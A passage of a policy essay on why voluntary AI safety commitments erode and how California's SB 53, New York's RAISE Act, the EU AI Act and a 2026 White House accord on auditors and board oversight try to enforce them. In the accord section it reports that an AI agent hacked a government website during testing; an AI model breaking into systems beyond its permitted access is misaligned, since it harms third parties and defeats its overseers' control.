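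Suppose a company must give up 1 unit of profit to keep a promise in the first year, and that amount doubles each year, while breaking the promise brings an expected penalty of 6 units. The company keeps its promise for three years, giving up 1, 2 and then 4 units, but breaks it in the fourth, when it would have to give up 8. Doubling the penalty to 12 delays the breach by only one year.

Because companies give up more over time by keeping their commitments, norms decay faster among companies than among states, and for a different reason. This rising sacrifice also makes a fixed fine less effective as the industry grows.

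The trend could slow or reverse. Engineers may find cheaper safeguards, and a company loses less business by making a promise if its rivals have to make the same one. Companies might also build their products and working habits around regular testing, much as people build their lives around a settled border. But borders become very quiet only after about two decades of peace, and Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause after 29 months.

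### Investors, staff and customers

A government that breaks a rule worries mainly about other governments, its army and its voters. A company has to keep up with competitors while retaining its investors, staff and customers, who can usually leave much more easily than citizens can leave a country.

Competition pushes companies to drop any promise that delays a release. Investors seem unlikely to restrain them much if they react as they did when companies missed their emissions targets. Customers may restrain them more. Stelling and colleagues note that a business that builds products on another company's model may inherit legal and operational risks, which gives it a reason to ask about safety. But such a business will probably care more about leaks and outages than about whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

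Staff could be the best check because they see the evaluations. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers and violations. Developers must also update them monthly on any investigation and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. However, many employees own shares in the company, so they may lose money if it delays a model.

Voluntary AI safety commitments are therefore likely to erode unevenly. Companies will probably keep promises longer when customers notice them than when the promises delay a release or protect people who aren't customers. Compliance with the 2023 White House commitments was uneven in roughly this way.

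### Governments can turn a promise into law

States have no government above them. The UN Security Council is meant to enforce the ban on force, but each of its five permanent members can veto action against itself. Hathaway and Patrick think three of the five now seem willing to abandon the ban. AI companies, however, operate under governments that can fine them and make their promises compulsory. This should slow the decay of their norms and could even reverse it.

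Brookings describes Senate Bill 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the public can evaluate and the state can enforce. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require a company to stop if a model crosses one. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

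The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception. OpenAI might therefore have violated the law with GPT-5.3-Codex even if it sincerely believed its narrower reading of its own rules, though the size of the fine depends on how severe the violation is. Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 may not settle the question, because he based it on older laws.

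New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and she signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Like California, New York will require large developers to publish frameworks. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and share enforcement with the Attorney General. The department can also write rules, which might let it demand more detail than California does.

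New York's RAISE Act originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. JD Supra reports that the state planned to reduce these to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendments delayed enforcement until 2027. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's legislators also weakened their bill after the technology industry lobbied them. Both laws therefore lost some force before any company could break them, which is another way rules can weaken without unpunished breaches.

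The European Union's AI Act goes further by imposing legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The code also commits them to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that level. Companies still choose the level, but they have to explain it to a regulator. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the act still applies to it.

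The act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, allows the European Commission to fine such developers from August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The European maximum also rises with revenue, so it should keep more of its deterrent effect as promises become more expensive to keep.

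| | Who writes the framework | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | The company | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The company | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | The company, to criteria in the code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

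Governments can also remove a legal duty. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without requiring federal safety frameworks. Senate Bill 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A company's legal duties could therefore end after an election or a vote in Congress, however well companies had met them.

### The White House Accord

By September 2026 the same White House wanted its own promises from companies. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Like Responsible Care, the accord followed a scandal. A week earlier OpenAI had revealed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website during testing (Euronews, *AI executives sign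 accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent external auditor. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, although its text says governments might eventually turn it into law.

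The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

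Outside auditors are an advance on the 2023 commitments, which nobody was assigned to monitor. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers they studied a score of zero for internal audit, so the internal teams may also be new to some companies. But the auditors have no set date to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

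It is also unclear how much the public will learn, since the auditors report to the board. Responsible Care's auditors had no emissions limit to enforce, and the new auditors could have just as little to enforce if each company writes the minimum standards its auditor applies.

The deadlines offer a small test of the erosion hypothesis, because outsiders can easily check whether a company has named an auditor. If one company missed the December date without consequences and others then missed the January one, that would fit the hypothesis. It would be weak evidence, though, because there are only six companies, the dates are only a month apart, and the same practical difficulties might delay all of them.

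### Do laws built on companies' own frameworks reward vague promises?

California, New York and the EU all rely on frameworks that companies write themselves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this approach, with similar bills in other American states. Critics object that it penalises companies for being specific. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that lies more than half the time on a particular test, and another promises "appropriate" safeguards against dishonesty. Both then release models that lie 72% of the time. The first has clearly broken its framework and could face a fine, while the second can argue that its safeguards were appropriate. The second company is legally safer even though its model is no more honest, so the first has an obvious incentive to remove the number from its framework.

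Most frameworks already leave companies discretion over important decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for these decisions. Gallagher concludes that rules written by the companies themselves "will converge on the weakest rules". She adds that auditing alone would not help. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied with its thin legal framework, because in her view the company designed it to be easy to follow.

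Defenders of the approach reply that detailed legal rules would soon become outdated. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a dilemma in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Senate Bill 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that later laws can use. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on that report and has since joined OpenAI, argues that technologists should take the lead because policymakers can't yet define the best standards.

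Senate Bill 53 provides some evidence for this reply. It covers models above a fixed amount of computing power, but the California Legislature expected that threshold to become outdated and told the state's technology department to review the law's main definitions every year. The definition of a critical safety incident became outdated even sooner, since the law had been in force for only about seven months when the attack on Hugging Face fell outside that definition.

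The reply is a good argument against writing technical limits into a statute, but a weaker one for letting each company write its own, because a specialist body could update shared standards without waiting for legislators. Gallagher points to accounting, where an independent non-profit supervised by a federal regulator writes the rules for American public companies. She also describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which governments would set the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

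Accounting had a large advantage over AI because accountants could already measure profits and debts in money, while AI developers have no agreed unit for the risk that a model will help make a weapon. The people who know enough to write AI standards also move easily between AI companies and their overseers. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives reports of AI incidents.

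A simpler reform would let companies decide what to promise in their frameworks but make them wait longer to weaken those promises. California could require a company to announce a weaker rule several months before it takes effect, instead of up to 30 days afterwards, and to apply the old rule to any model it releases in the meantime. Legislators wouldn't have to predict which tests will matter in two years. But companies would have another reason to promise little in the first place, so the reform would work best alongside minimum standards that the companies don't write themselves.
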